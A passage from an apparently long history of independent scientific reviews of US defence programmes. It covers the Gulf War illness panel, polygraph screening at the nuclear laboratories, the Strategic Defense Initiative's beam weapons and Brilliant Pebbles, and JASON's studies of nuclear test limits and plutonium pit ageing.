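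Khamisiyah does not contradict the literal wording of the task force's statement, because it is in Iraq and not in Kuwait or Saudi Arabia. But the task force had been asked to cover the whole war and its aftermath, and a sick veteran would hardly have read the finding so narrowly. United Nations inspectors had found chemical rockets at Khamisiyah in October 1991, two years before the task force first met. The American government therefore had access to the relevant information, even if nobody in it had connected the inspectors' report with the engineers' demolition.

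Critics later alleged that Lederberg had a conflict of interest because he had been a director of the American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit supplier of microbes to laboratories. The Collection had shipped anthrax and other cultures to Iraq in the 1980s under US government export licences, and a finding that Iraq had infected American troops would have embarrassed it. The connection was a good reason to choose another chairman, or at least to explain the choice publicly. But it does not explain the panel's mistake, because the Collection did not supply nerve gas, and no later inquiry has established that Iraq used biological weapons in the war.

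The evidence points to poor data and does not show that the Pentagon had captured Lederberg's panel. The panel depended on military and intelligence records and gave too much weight to the absence of evidence in them. Its conclusion did suit the Pentagon, which faced claims from veterans and questions about its gas detectors. But nobody has shown that the members doubted the conclusion when they signed it, or that officials knew about Khamisiyah and hid it from them. Such proof would change the verdict. The arrangement was still bad, because the department whose conduct was in question wrote the charge, appointed the panel and controlled much of the evidence.

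Later reviews did not end the suspicion. The House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight's *Gulf War Veterans' Illnesses* (1997) accused the Pentagon and the Department of Veterans Affairs of still resisting strong evidence of toxic causes. California Healthline's *Panel Clears Pentagon of Cover-Up in Gulf War Syndrome* reported that a presidential oversight board later cleared the Pentagon of a cover-up, but that advocacy groups complained the board was too close to the Pentagon.

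The task force's medical conclusion is harder to judge than its statement about exposure. Discover's *Gulf War Syndrome Is a Real Illness, Federal Study Finds* described a later report, ordered by Congress, that linked the illness to chemical exposures and not just to combat stress. The Academies' Institute of Medicine was less confident. Medical News Today reported its finding that research costing more than $500 million between 1994 and 2014 had brought little substantial progress in understanding the illness.

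### Psychic powers and the tanker lease

Both bodies also gave their sponsors unwelcome findings. In 1984 the Army Research Institute asked the National Research Council, which runs the Academies' studies, to assess unusual ways of improving soldiers' performance, ranging from mental rehearsal to remote viewing, the supposed ability to see distant places by psychic means. Companies were promoting some of these techniques aggressively, and the army had a large training budget to protect.

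The committee spent two years on the study and announced its results in December 1987, shortly before the report appeared as a book. Its chairman, John Swets, told reporters that its strongest conclusions were perhaps those on parapsychology. It found "no scientific justification" in 130 years of research for believing that parapsychological phenomena exist. According to *Enhancing Human Performance*, a summary in the journal *Psychological Science*, the committee also found little or no support for neurolinguistic programming as a way to influence people and mixed results for methods of building group cohesion, but thought mental practice of motor skills deserved more study.

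In their *Reply to the National Research Council Study on Parapsychology*, parapsychologists objected that the committee's two main evaluators of the field had been publicly committed sceptics before they joined. They also reported that Swets had asked Robert Rosenthal, a Harvard psychologist, to withdraw the part of his commissioned paper that rated some of the experiments fairly highly. Rosenthal refused. If their account is accurate, the request was a poor way to handle inconvenient evidence, and it shows that a panel independent of its sponsor can still lack balance. The verdict may still have been right, since extrasensory perception would need much stronger and more repeatable evidence than these experiments provided.

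The army commissioned further work from the committee rather than punishing it, and the National Research Council published the group's second report on human performance a few years later. Despite the verdict, a secret programme of psychic spying, or remote viewing, which the committee had not been asked to judge, continued until 1995. When the Central Intelligence Agency approached the Academies that year about evaluating the programme, the National Research Council's *Letter from NRC* (1995) referred the agency to the 1988 report. The agency had other reviewers examine the programme and then closed it.

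The air force's plan to acquire 100 refuelling tankers from Boeing was a more serious test than parapsychology, which was never a flagship programme. The air force argued that corrosion was making its oldest tankers, the KC-135Es, too expensive to keep, and wanted to lease new aircraft quickly. By early 2004 the deal was in trouble, because Boeing had hired the air force official who negotiated it, and prosecutors were investigating. Congress had also demanded an independent assessment of the old fleet. The deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, asked the DSB to provide it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005).

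The Defense Science Board finished *Aerial Refueling Requirements* (2004) that May. It described the corrosion as "manageable" and found no compelling reason to buy the aircraft immediately, as the Associated Press' *767 fuel tanker deal takes another hit* (2004) reported. Officials could put off most of the spending if they accepted higher maintenance costs, which the task force thought might grow less than the air force had estimated. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rumsfeld Delays Tanker Decision* noted that the board had also examined metal fatigue, which depends on how much an aircraft flies. Tankers that had spent decades mostly waiting on alert had used up little of their airframes' life.

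Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, had said he would not act until he read the report. Two weeks after the findings became public, he postponed his decision, and the U.S. Air Force acknowledged in *Rumsfeld defers tanker lease decision* (2004) that he had relied partly on the task force. Congress killed the lease later that year. The board's technical judgement looked less sound in September, when the air force grounded 29 KC-135Es for safety reasons. But the board had not claimed that every aircraft was fit to fly without repairs, and the air force managed without a quick replacement. It retired the last KC-135Es in 2009, two years before it ordered new tankers from Boeing after a competition.

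The tanker report shows that a board appointed by the Pentagon could contradict one of the armed services. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. The defence secretary's office, not the air force, had requested the report, Congress was waiting for it, and the scandal had already made the lease hard to defend. A blunt report in 2002, when the deal still had strong support, would have been better evidence of the board's independence.

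### Lie detectors at the nuclear laboratories

In 1999, after allegations that China had stolen American warhead designs, the Department of Energy proposed giving lie detector tests to more of the people who worked on nuclear secrets. Congress made the tests compulsory that October and raised the number of people covered to 13,000, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). The department then asked the Academies' National Research Council to study whether the tests worked.

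A polygraph records signs such as heart rate, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. Because truthful people can be nervous and practised liars can stay calm, their readings overlap. The examiner therefore has to choose a threshold, the level of reaction that counts as failing. Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who chaired the study, told IT World Canada that a low threshold labels many truthful people as deceptive, while a high one lets too many liars through. People can also learn to alter their reactions, for instance by silently counting backwards.

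The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found that, in controlled experiments, a polygraph could distinguish lies from truth much better than chance for people untrained in beating the test. Across 52 sets of laboratory results, the median score on an accuracy index was 0.86, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The committee expected the polygraph to do worse in real screening, where the questions are vaguer, and called the overall evidence "scanty and scientifically weak".

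The committee illustrated the difficulty with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 that includes ten spies, and generously assumed that the test had an accuracy index of 0.90. If the examiners set the threshold to catch 80% of spies, eight spies fail the test, but so do 1,598 of the 9,990 honest employees, or about 16%. The examiners can raise the threshold until almost no honest person fails, but then most of the spies pass.

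| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to protect honest employees |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Honest employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Honest employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Spies among those who fail | 1 in 201 | About 1 in 20 |

Because spies are rare, almost everyone who failed the test at the laboratories would be innocent. With the lower threshold, security officers would have to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies, and two more spies would pass. If police used the same threshold on 100 suspects, half of them guilty, 40 guilty people and 8 innocent ones would fail, so five out of six failures would be correct. Fienberg warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead officials to neglect other precautions, CBS News reported.

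The report gave the department a plain negative answer on a programme that Congress had required. Senators Jeff Bingaman and Pete Domenici of New Mexico, which has two of the three nuclear weapons laboratories, urged the department to abolish the tests, according to *Can Polygraphs Detect Spies?*, an extract from the Washington Post's coverage. They had also sponsored the law that required the department to write a new polygraph rule based on the study.

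In April 2003 the department initially proposed to keep its existing programme almost unchanged, arguing that the polygraph was only one of several tools and that the damage a spy could do justified many false alarms. The first argument has some force, because a failed test need not end a career if it only prompts a closer look. The committee also accepted that fear of the test might deter some people or lead them to confess. But none of this made the results more accurate. After further criticism in the Senate, the department narrowed its plans. A new rule, which took effect in October 2006, ended routine testing of everyone in the covered jobs and generally required a specific reason for a test, such as unexplained foreign contacts, but it kept random tests for some employees. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed abolishing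 polygraph screening among the options before Congress.

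## The Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983 to 1993

Ronald Reagan staked more on missile defence than any president had staked on tankers or lie detectors. In a televised speech on 23 March 1983, he asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Baucom (2004) notes in *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles* that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had urged Reagan a month earlier to give missile defence more weight. But Reagan's goal of eliminating the threat from strategic missiles was far more ambitious. In April 1984 the Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, under Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, to find out whether such a defence was feasible.

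The plan depended on destroying Soviet missiles in the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight while their engines burn. One missile could carry ten warheads as well as decoys, and a defender who waited until they were released would have to sort through them all. The American Physical Society's *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* estimated that the Soviet Union could launch half a million or more warheads and decoys. Even a boost-phase defence that stopped 80% of the missiles would leave at least 100,000 objects for later layers of the defence. To hit missiles so early, the defender needs either weapons already in orbit or beams that cross thousands of kilometres almost instantly.

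The scientists who assessed the programme had different ties to it. The American Physical Society chose its own panel and the question it would study. The Defense Science Board reported to the defence secretary, who had already committed himself to the project. The Office of Technology Assessment worked for Congress, and JASON studied one weapon for the programme office.

### The Physical Society's panel

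The American Physical Society's council authorised its study of directed-energy weapons in November 1983. According to Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*, the Pentagon's research chief, Richard DeLauer, endorsed an independent study because it could help in "coalescing scientific opinion in fulfillment of the President's aims". Abrahamson and the White House science adviser later promised to cooperate. The panel saw secret data and received extensive help from government laboratories and contractors, but the society defined the panel's task and applied to two private foundations for funding.

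Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard, who had shared a Nobel prize for work on lasers, led the panel with Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories, the inventor of the carbon dioxide laser. Five of the 15 members worked for the air force's weapons laboratory, the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory, the US Military Academy or Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre that MIT runs for the Pentagon. Edwin Salpeter, another member, had objected to any association with the government during the Vietnam War. The separate committee that reviewed the draft included Wolfgang Panofsky and Herbert York, who had both opposed the Safeguard missile defence, and Michael May of the Livermore weapons laboratory.

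The panel studied lasers and particle beams, which most people expected to be central to the defence. It did not examine interceptors that destroy missiles by colliding with them, and it did not estimate costs.

### Power, beam quality and distance

A laser beam spreads as it travels, however good the optics are. The smallest possible angle of spread, in radians, is roughly the wavelength of the light divided by the width of the mirror that aims the beam. Realistic figures, taken from a later debate over the study, are a 20-megawatt chemical laser in orbit with a wavelength of 2.7 micrometres (millionths of a metre) and a 10-metre mirror.

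1. The beam spreads by 2.7 micrometres divided by 10 metres, or 0.27 millionths of a radian.
2. At 1,000 kilometres the spot is therefore about 27 centimetres wide. The centre receives about 20 kilowatts per square centimetre.
3. At 2,000 kilometres the spot is twice as wide and covers four times the area, so the centre receives only about 5 kilowatts.
4. If flaws in the laser or mirror double the spread, the intensity falls by another factor of four, to a little over 1 kilowatt.

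With the flawed beam, the laser would need 16 times the power, or 320 megawatts, to deliver the original 20 kilowatts at 2,000 kilometres. Beam quality, or how close a beam comes to the minimum spread, therefore matters as much as power. A weaker spot also has to stay on the missile for longer, but if ten lasers have 100 seconds to destroy 1,000 missiles, each has only one second per missile.

Laser beams with shorter wavelengths spread less, so a 4-megawatt visible-light laser with a 4-metre mirror would be about as bright as the 20-megawatt chemical laser. The panel therefore thought some shorter-wavelength lasers were more promising, although they were much further from the power they needed.

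| Weapon | Best result at the time | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride chemical laser | More than 1 megawatt | 20 times the power (first printed as 100) |
| Atomic iodine laser | 5 kilowatts | At least 100,000 times the power |
| Excimer laser, which fires ultraviolet pulses | 10 kilojoules a pulse | At least 10,000 times the energy |
| Free electron laser, powered by an electron beam | Peaks of 1 megawatt at a useful wavelength | Peaks 100,000 to a million times higher, using partly untested physics |
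| Neutral particle beam | Several hundred million volts, but at too low a current | 100 times the voltage and firing time at the required current |
| X-ray laser, powered by a nuclear explosion | A working demonstration | Unknown until experiments confirmed the physics |

The panel concluded that every candidate needed to improve in power and beam quality by a factor of at least 100. Mirrors, tracking and power supplies needed similar advances, and all these advances had to be compatible with one another. Ground-based lasers would also need several sites because of cloud. The panel calculated that five sites in different climates would give a 99.7% chance that at least one had a clear sky, which implies that each site would be unusable about three days in ten.

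In its report's best-known sentence, the panel estimated that it would take "a decade or more of intensive research" to make an informed decision about whether beam weapons would be effective and survive attack. This was an estimate of when the government could know whether to build them, not of when they would be ready. The panel did not declare beam weapons impossible. It was more negative about survival, calling the ability of weapons in orbit to withstand attack "highly questionable". A satellite follows a known path for years, and its mirrors and sensors are more fragile than a missile, so a laser too weak to stop missiles might still destroy the satellites defending against them.

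### Seven months in security review

Because the panel had used secret data, the government had to clear the report. In September 1986 the panel submitted a version of more than 800 typed pages that it considered unclassified. The programme office told the members in December that roughly half of it was secret. The members went through the report with officials paragraph by paragraph and then rewrote sections, often replacing official information with their own calculations or published references.

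In January 1987 an official said the report would probably come out within a couple of weeks. Instead it went to lawyers and classification officers at the State Department, the Energy Department, the armed services and the defence secretary's office. In March Patel received a version with cuts that the panel and its reviewers thought would damage the report's integrity. He negotiated to restore some of the material, accepted a few last changes in April and released the report on 23 April.

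The review committee acknowledged "small but significant deletions", particularly about how an attacker could defeat the defence. This was some of the material least helpful to the programme, but a government might also have good reason to keep it secret. The main conclusions survived. Officials could delay and cut the report, but they could not replace its conclusions with their own because the society owned it.

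The delay also made the report easier to attack. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization had been holding the text since September, yet in its *Perspectives on the American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987), officials complained that recent progress had made the report out of date.

### The critics and the authors' replies

The programme office praised the technical chapters but called the conclusions "subjective and unduly pessimistic". It reported that its free electron laser now worked in visible light, at a wavelength 800 times shorter than before. This was progress, but officials gave no figure for the laser's power at that wavelength, and the panel had identified high power at short wavelengths as the hard part. Officials also called the remaining work on particle beams "a modest extrapolation", although they had tested the full beam at only 5 million electronvolts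 and a weapon would need a few hundred million.

The office had a stronger case against the ten-year estimate. Its director for beam weapons pointed out that the chapters contained no analysis to support a timetable. Petras Avizonis, a panel member from the air force laboratory, told a newspaper that a single figure for so many technologies was a "tremendous" overgeneralisation, and that some might take much less than ten years and others longer. Kim Holmes of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, made the same complaint in *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* (1987). But he also wrote that the programme's own scientists had long expected some beam weapons to take at least ten years, so he was partly objecting that the conclusion was not new.

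Holmes's better argument was that the panel had left out interceptors that destroy their targets by collision, which the Pentagon now planned to deploy first. The panel had stated this limit openly, and the Pentagon had changed its emphasis during the study. Still, newspaper readers could easily mistake a verdict on lasers for one on the whole programme. The society's council encouraged this confusion the day after the report came out by adopting a separate statement against any early commitment to deployment. The programme office found that at least several panel members had not been consulted. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the society who chaired the programme's own science advisory committee, told a group of House Republicans that the council had made a political declaration. He weakened his case by comparing the society's publishing standards to the decline of German physics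 journals under the Nazis.

The most detailed criticism came from Gregory Canavan, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. In *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987), he argued ten points with the panel's two leaders. He was right about one prominent number, the chemical laser's shortfall in power. The summary had calculated it from an output of 200 kilowatts, but a laser had already exceeded 1 megawatt. The requirement was still about 20 megawatts, so the gap was a factor of 20, not 100. Bloembergen and Patel corrected what they called a clerical error, and blamed it on classification rules that had changed during the review. They added that nobody could scale up the record-breaking design much further, so a weapon would need a different one.

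The other disagreements were mostly about assumptions.

| Question | Canavan | Bloembergen and Patel |
|---|---|---|
| Typical range from an orbiting laser to its target | About 720 kilometres | About 2,000 kilometres |
| Warheads a missile could still carry after adding a heat shield | 30 to 50% | 60 to 70% |
| Energy an excimer laser must produce for each missile | 6 megajoules | At least 100 megajoules |
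| Power of free electron lasers on the ground | 4 megawatts each, with many lasers | 1,000 megawatts for a single laser |

The difference in range alone changes the required power by a factor of almost eight, because power rises with the square of distance. Canavan got his shorter range by putting many small lasers in low orbits. The panel's leaders replied that low satellites would be easier to attack.

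The programme office agreed with Canavan that one free electron laser need not engage every missile. Bloembergen and Patel answered that dividing the job would not reduce the total power, since fifty lasers of 4 megawatts make 200 megawatts. The light would also have to travel up through the atmosphere and bounce off relay mirrors to reach its target, which would enlarge the spot and raise the power needed at least fivefold, to 1,000 megawatts. Canavan had left out the relay mirrors, and the programme's own designers had already rejected a system of many small ground-based lasers. Bloembergen and Patel had the stronger case, but Canavan had shown that some of their numbers depended heavily on which design they assumed.

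Later events supported the panel's caution more clearly than its timetable. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *1990 Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1990) recorded a particle beam fired from a rocket in space and the first firing of a chemical laser called Alpha. It listed beam weapons as "follow-on" systems rather than part of the first defence. In 1997, ten years after the study, the United States still had no beam weapon that could defend it against ballistic missiles. This does not prove that the research needed a decade, because the Soviet Union had collapsed in the meantime, removing much of the reason for the programme.

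### The Everett panel and the congressional studies

By 1988 the Pentagon was planning a first phase that combined ground-based and space-based interceptors with several new kinds of sensor. Its estimated cost had risen from $40–60 billion to $75–100 billion. Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, asked a DSB panel to review the plans. Robert Everett, a former president of the MITRE Corporation, chaired the panel, and the eight other participants included a Bell Laboratories executive and a former chairman of United Technologies, a defence contractor. Another participant, Walter Morrow of Lincoln Laboratory, had also served on the Physical Society's panel.

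In its report, the Defense Science Board (1988) recommended replacing the single large deployment with steps that would each be useful on their own:

1. 100 long-range interceptors on the ground, guided at first by existing warning sensors
2. Better warning satellites
3. Short-range interceptors to protect the national leadership in Washington
4. More ground-based interceptors and better sensors
5. Interceptors in space
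6. Lasers and particle beams

The panel thought the first step was within the country's demonstrated abilities and would probably comply with the 1972 treaty on missile defence. But that step would protect only against accidents, blackmail or small attacks, and have limited capability against countermeasures. The system would not meet the military's requirement for the first phase until about the fifth step.

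The advice was polite but fairly candid. The panel accepted the aim of eventually building a larger system and did not tell Carlucci that it would fail. But it warned that trying to finish every part at once was "very risky", and it put the beam weapons last. Carlucci was still considering the advice that April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). He did not adopt its main point, since the first-phase plan that went before the Pentagon's acquisition board in October still included space-based interceptors. The Pentagon did not hold the advice against Everett, and asked him to lead another review the next year.

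Carlucci was less receptive to the Office of Technology Assessment, and rejected its report to Congress in a television interview that same month. The Los Angeles Times summarised the report as calling the programme unworkable. The office had already published a study of missile defence technology in 1985. Critics could not easily call the office one-sided, because its advisory panel included both David Parnas, a computer scientist who opposed the programme, and senior people from Los Alamos, Livermore, MITRE and the Aerospace Corporation. The programme's chief scientist attended as an observer.

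Canavan accused the office's analysts of one significant mistake, which was to assume that the "bus", the stage that releases a missile's warheads, was invulnerable after the main engines burned out. If they did assume this, they made the defender's task look harder than it was. But Carlucci could do no more than disagree in public, because the report belonged to Congress, which was deciding how much to spend.

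### What JASON found about Brilliant Pebbles

The first design for space-based interceptors packed about ten of them into each large satellite, or "garage", so one Soviet weapon could destroy all ten. Lowell Wood, a physicist at Livermore, proposed thousands of small interceptors that would orbit separately, find missiles with their own sensors and collide with them. He called them Brilliant Pebbles. Wood hoped that mass production and largely commercial parts would bring the price down to $100,000 each, or $700 million for 7,000, excluding launch costs. Other estimates in 1989 ranged from $250,000 to $1 million each, or up to $7 billion for the same number.

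Dick Cheney, defence secretary under President George H. W. Bush, made Brilliant Pebbles the centrepiece of the programme in April 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Brilliant Pebbles’ a Last Hope?* reported that critics immediately called it unaffordable and technically impossible. The programme office arranged reviews by JASON and the Defense Science Board that summer.

In the passages that Baucom quotes from its report, JASON found that "there does not appear to be any obvious technological show-stopper" and that research on the interceptors deserved continued support. It liked the idea of interceptors that did not depend on a few vulnerable command satellites. The programme office cited the review in support. Some accounts claim that JASON found the interceptors unsound, but the quoted passages do not fit that claim. Other critics judged the scheme impossible, and people may later have attributed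 their verdict to JASON.

JASON endorsed the idea but identified three serious problems. Readily available parts might not perform well enough, commercial electronics were not hardened against nuclear explosions, and there were "serious countermeasures threats". The first two could undermine Wood's argument about cost, because JASON thought some essential parts might not be available off the shelf. It listed six kinds of countermeasure for further study, four of them classified, and wanted capable teams to play attacker and defender before anyone decided which countermeasures would work. Baucom was the missile defence agency's historian and quoted mainly from the executive summary, so the full report could be harsher. But it would have to contradict its summary to support the claim that JASON had rejected the idea.

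The programme's chief scientist, O'Dean Judd, helped set up the review. Years later he told Baucom that he had already been certain the concept was sound and that JASON's agreement would be valuable validation. Some people had opposed using JASON because they expected it to be biased against the interceptors. Judd also thought it important to state the absence of major flaws as strongly as possible, so that opponents could not use the report against the programme. This evidence shows what the sponsor wanted from JASON, but not that Judd wrote the sentence or that JASON's members disbelieved it. The members also kept the word "obvious" and put the three problems in the same sentence.

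In December 1989 the Defense Science Board's task force, again under Everett, reached a similar conclusion but gave more specific advice. It reported no fundamental flaws in Brilliant Pebbles, but called the design "neither complete nor stable". It advised the Pentagon not to put Brilliant Pebbles into the official plan yet, and to keep developing the older interceptor alongside it for about two years while engineers resolved the critical issues. It also recommended more work on countermeasures, and flight tests that gathered data instead of demonstrating a favoured design.

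The two reviews were not fully independent of each other. JASON's study leader, John Cornwall, briefed the task force in July, and ten of its twelve members attended. Only two members had attended the two-day meeting at Livermore earlier that month, although the laboratory's scientists briefed the task force on other occasions.

Cheney presented both reviews to Congress in the covering letter to the 1990 report. He called adding Brilliant Pebbles to the planned defence one of the programme's biggest breakthroughs. He wrote that JASON and the DSB had recommended continuing to pursue it, had found no "showstoppers", and had suggested technical improvements that the programme was making. These statements were true or nearly true, but he left out the threats from countermeasures and the DSB's advice to wait before changing the plan. The programme did keep the older interceptor as a backup, as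 the DSB had wanted. Cheney also told Congress that the new interceptors could cut the cost of the first phase from $69 billion to about $55 billion.

The first flight test of Brilliant Pebbles, in August 1990, showed little because a faulty separation bolt cut off the data 81 seconds after launch. GAO noted that estimates of the whole constellation's performance came from computer simulations, the only method available at that stage. In *ASATs vs Brilliant Pebbles*, Livermore's own analysts examined manoeuvring, decoys and defensive rockets as ways to protect the interceptors from Soviet anti-satellite weapons, and found none that was clearly economical.

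In January 1991 President Bush redirected the programme towards defence against limited attacks, a more modest aim and closer to what Everett's panel had proposed in 1988. Two years later, under pressure from Congress over funding and development, the programme office reduced Brilliant Pebbles to a technology demonstration. Spending on it between October 1989 and November 1993 came to nearly $1.1 billion, according to a Department of Defense audit. Because the Pentagon never deployed the interceptors, nobody learned whether they could have overcome the problems JASON identified. The question is relevant again because, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), Brilliant Pebbles is more or less the design now under consideration.

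## Nuclear tests and ageing warheads, 1995 to 2026

The United States held its last underground nuclear test in September 1992, and President Bill Clinton then sought a treaty to ban such tests everywhere. Under a ban, the Department of Energy, which owns the weapons laboratories, would have to judge without test explosions whether old warheads still worked. In 1995 it asked JASON how much very small tests would help.

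The question mattered because governments had not agreed on what a ban would cover. In *The Maintenance of Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Without Nuclear Explosion Testing*, Garwin (1995) recalled that some nuclear-armed states expected a "comprehensive" ban to permit explosions equal to 2 kilograms, or even 100 tons, of ordinary explosive. Some American officials and members of Congress wanted to keep testing at several hundred tons. Garwin pointed out that a warhead of that power, weighing a few tens of kilograms, would be a significant weapon.

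### What small tests could teach

A modern warhead explodes in two stages. In the first, called the primary, chemical explosives crush the pit, a hollow plutonium shell, until a fission chain reaction starts. Richard Garwin and Frank von Hippel describe the next step in their foreword to Spaulding's *Plutonium Pit Production* (2025). The fission releases energy equal to hundreds of tons of explosive and heats deuterium and tritium gas inside the pit. The gases fuse and release a burst of neutrons, which split more plutonium and raise the yield to about 10,000 tons (10 kilotons). Weapon designers call this boosting. If boosting falls short, the primary may not set off the much larger second stage.

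Sidney Drell, who had contradicted the Pentagon over Safeguard, chaired the study. He recruited four veterans of the weapons laboratories as full authors. Two had designed primaries, one had designed second stages, and the fourth had run the engineering of stockpile weapons at Sandia. In *Nuclear Testing*, Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995) considered each possible limit on yield.

| Yield | What a test could show | The panel's view |
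|---|---|---|
| Under 4 pounds | That an accidental detonation at one point causes no nuclear explosion | Existing US weapons needed no further check, and engineers would have to alter the primary drastically to keep the yield so low |
| Up to 100 tons | Part of the fission process before boosting | A partial and possibly misleading guide to performance |
| Up to 500 tons | Whether the boost gas ignites and begins to burn | Of some use, but only if the tests never stopped |
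| Above about 10 kilotons | Whether a repaired primary reaches full yield and ignites the second stage | Necessary only for a grave fault, which the panel did not expect |

The strongest argument for small tests applied to those with an explosive yield of 500 tons. Advocates told the panel that if a primary's boost gas began to burn properly, designers could extrapolate to the primary's full yield with some confidence. The panel accepted this, but pointed out that the tests were meant to guard against problems many years later. By then the laboratories would have replaced ageing parts, perhaps using different manufacturing methods, and tests on the old parts would reveal little about the new ones. The United States would have to keep testing remanufactured weapons indefinitely, so the treaty would limit the size of tests instead of banning them.

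Garwin, who also co-wrote the study, raised another problem. The start of the burn might be less sensitive to small faults than the full yield is, and the test would then miss them. If it was more sensitive, a good warhead might fail the test, and designers might replace it with a new design that needed full-scale testing.

The panel thought other measures deserved priority, such as inspecting warheads more closely, remaking worn parts and refreshing the boost gas more often. It also reviewed past faults that had required nuclear tests to resolve, and traced most of them to incomplete design work that the laboratories had since corrected. It concluded that the United States could safely join a permanent test ban, provided the treaty had the usual clause allowing a country to withdraw to protect its supreme national interests.

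Drell briefed senior officials and the heads of the three weapons laboratories in July. The summary was unclassified, but the Energy Department owned it and had not cleared it for release. On 4 August a senator read out an extract to support spending $50 million on the smallest kind of test. Garwin complained that the extract had been taken out of context. The department gave the full text to another senator, James Exon, the same day. A week later Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on tests of any size.

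The study probably influenced how strict a ban Clinton sought, given Drell's briefings and the timing. But Clinton already wanted a test ban, so the finding was unwelcome mainly to advocates of testing. Mello (1995) had argued in *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, a review of JASON's 1994 study of the Energy Department's plans for maintaining warheads, that Drell and many other members were too close to the department to be independent. He also complained that the department had not asked JASON which of its projects were essential. His criticism applies to some extent to the 1995 study, which endorsed the same costly research programme as the alternative to testing. But the four weapons veterans had built their careers on tested designs, so their agreement made the finding more persuasive.

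Clinton signed the treaty in 1996, and the Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents argued, among other things, that nobody could vouch for old warheads without testing them. The United States has not resumed testing, so the main way to check whether the 1995 panel's confidence was justified has been to study how the warheads age.

### How plutonium ages

Each year about one in 30,000 atoms of plutonium-239, the main kind in a pit, decays into uranium, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report*. At that rate a pit loses only about a third of 1% of its plutonium in a century. The greater worry is damage to the surrounding metal. Each decaying atom ejects a helium nucleus and recoils, and both knock other atoms out of place. Spaulding reports that these collisions displace more than half of the atoms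 in any ten-year period. Much of the damage repairs itself as atoms settle back into an orderly pattern.

Scientists feared that the damage would make the metal swell, that helium bubbles would weaken it, or that its crystal structure would change. Manufacturers add gallium to hold the plutonium in one crystal form, and another form differs from it in volume by nearly 20%, so a shift between them could crack the pit. In *Pit Lifetime*, Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007) reported no evidence of this swelling, and found that changes of form were slow and did little harm to the bulk of the metal. About 0.5% of the plutonium is a different isotope that decays into americium with a half-life of 14.4 years. If such changes in composition were the only kind of ageing, pits would last from several hundred to over a thousand years.

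Strength was the least understood property. Old plutonium resists slow stretching better than new plutonium, but an implosion deforms the metal far faster, and nobody knew how well the slow test results applied to implosions. To study greater ages, the laboratories add plutonium-238, which decays much faster, so a sample accumulates many decades of damage in a few years.

A pit can change without failing, so the laboratories compare a margin with an uncertainty. The margin is the gap between the lowest yield they expect from the primary and the lowest yield that will set off the second stage. The uncertainty is how far wrong their estimates might be. A warhead passes its yearly assessment if the margin exceeds the uncertainty, and JASON defined a pit's lifetime as the time until the two become equal.

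As an invented example, suppose a new primary has a margin of 10 units and an uncertainty of 4, and ageing removes 0.05 units of margin a year. The margin falls to the level of the uncertainty after 120 years. If scientists know so little about ageing that the uncertainty also grows by 0.05 units a year, the margin falls to that level after 60 years, even though the metal ages no faster. A primary that starts with a margin of 5 and a constant uncertainty of 4 lasts 20 years. Research can lengthen an estimated lifetime by reducing the uncertainty, and better boost gas can lengthen it by raising the margin. JASON warned that when a warhead's margin starts close to its uncertainty, different ways of handling errors give quite different lifetimes.

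### The 2006 study and the 2019 letter

In the early 2000s the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) wanted a new plant to replace Rocky Flats, the Colorado factory that had stopped making pits in 1989. Martz and Schwartz (2003) identified the minimum lifetime of existing pits as a key variable in deciding how large the plant should be and when to build it. The campaign group Tri-Valley CAREs said the official estimate was 45 years. Another group, Nuclear Watch New Mexico, asked Senator Jeff Bingaman to require an independent review. He added the requirement to the defence act for 2004, and JASON took on the review.

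JASON examined the laboratories' own research, including old test results from pits of different ages, experiments on plutonium and computer simulations, but did no experiments itself. In 2006 it found that most types of primary had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years". The laboratories had proposed or begun clear remedies for the others. The laboratories themselves estimated that most pits would last at least 85 years, according to Arms Control Wonk (2006). Six of the 13 JASON authors had also worked on the 1995 test study, so they knew the subject well, but the same few people were repeatedly judging the same laboratories.

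JASON stated this finding plainly, though it was awkward for the NNSA, which wanted a factory. The NNSA announced it that November but stressed in its press release that plutonium was "but one variable" and that explosives and other parts also age. That is true, but technicians can replace those parts without making a new pit. Later experiments supported JASON's finding. According to Spaulding, Livermore reported in 2012 that plutonium with the equivalent of 150 years of damage showed no harmful changes.

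JASON returned to pit ageing in a short letter report in 2019, with its detailed findings in a secret appendix. It saw no "impending issues for the stockpile", but complained that the laboratories had not given ageing enough priority over the previous decade, and worried that their computer codes might not be valid for old pits. It urged the United States to resume making pits "as expeditiously as possible" while research continued.

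The letter urged haste because rebuilding the factories and the expertise would take a long time, and even if all went well, the stockpile would by then contain some pits that were 80 years old. It did not estimate when a pit would fail. In the Federation of American Scientists' *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production* (2020), Stephen Young of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the letter "provides no data at all on anything" to support its call for speed. Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland inferred from the letter that scientists still could not say at what age plutonium would degrade a primary.

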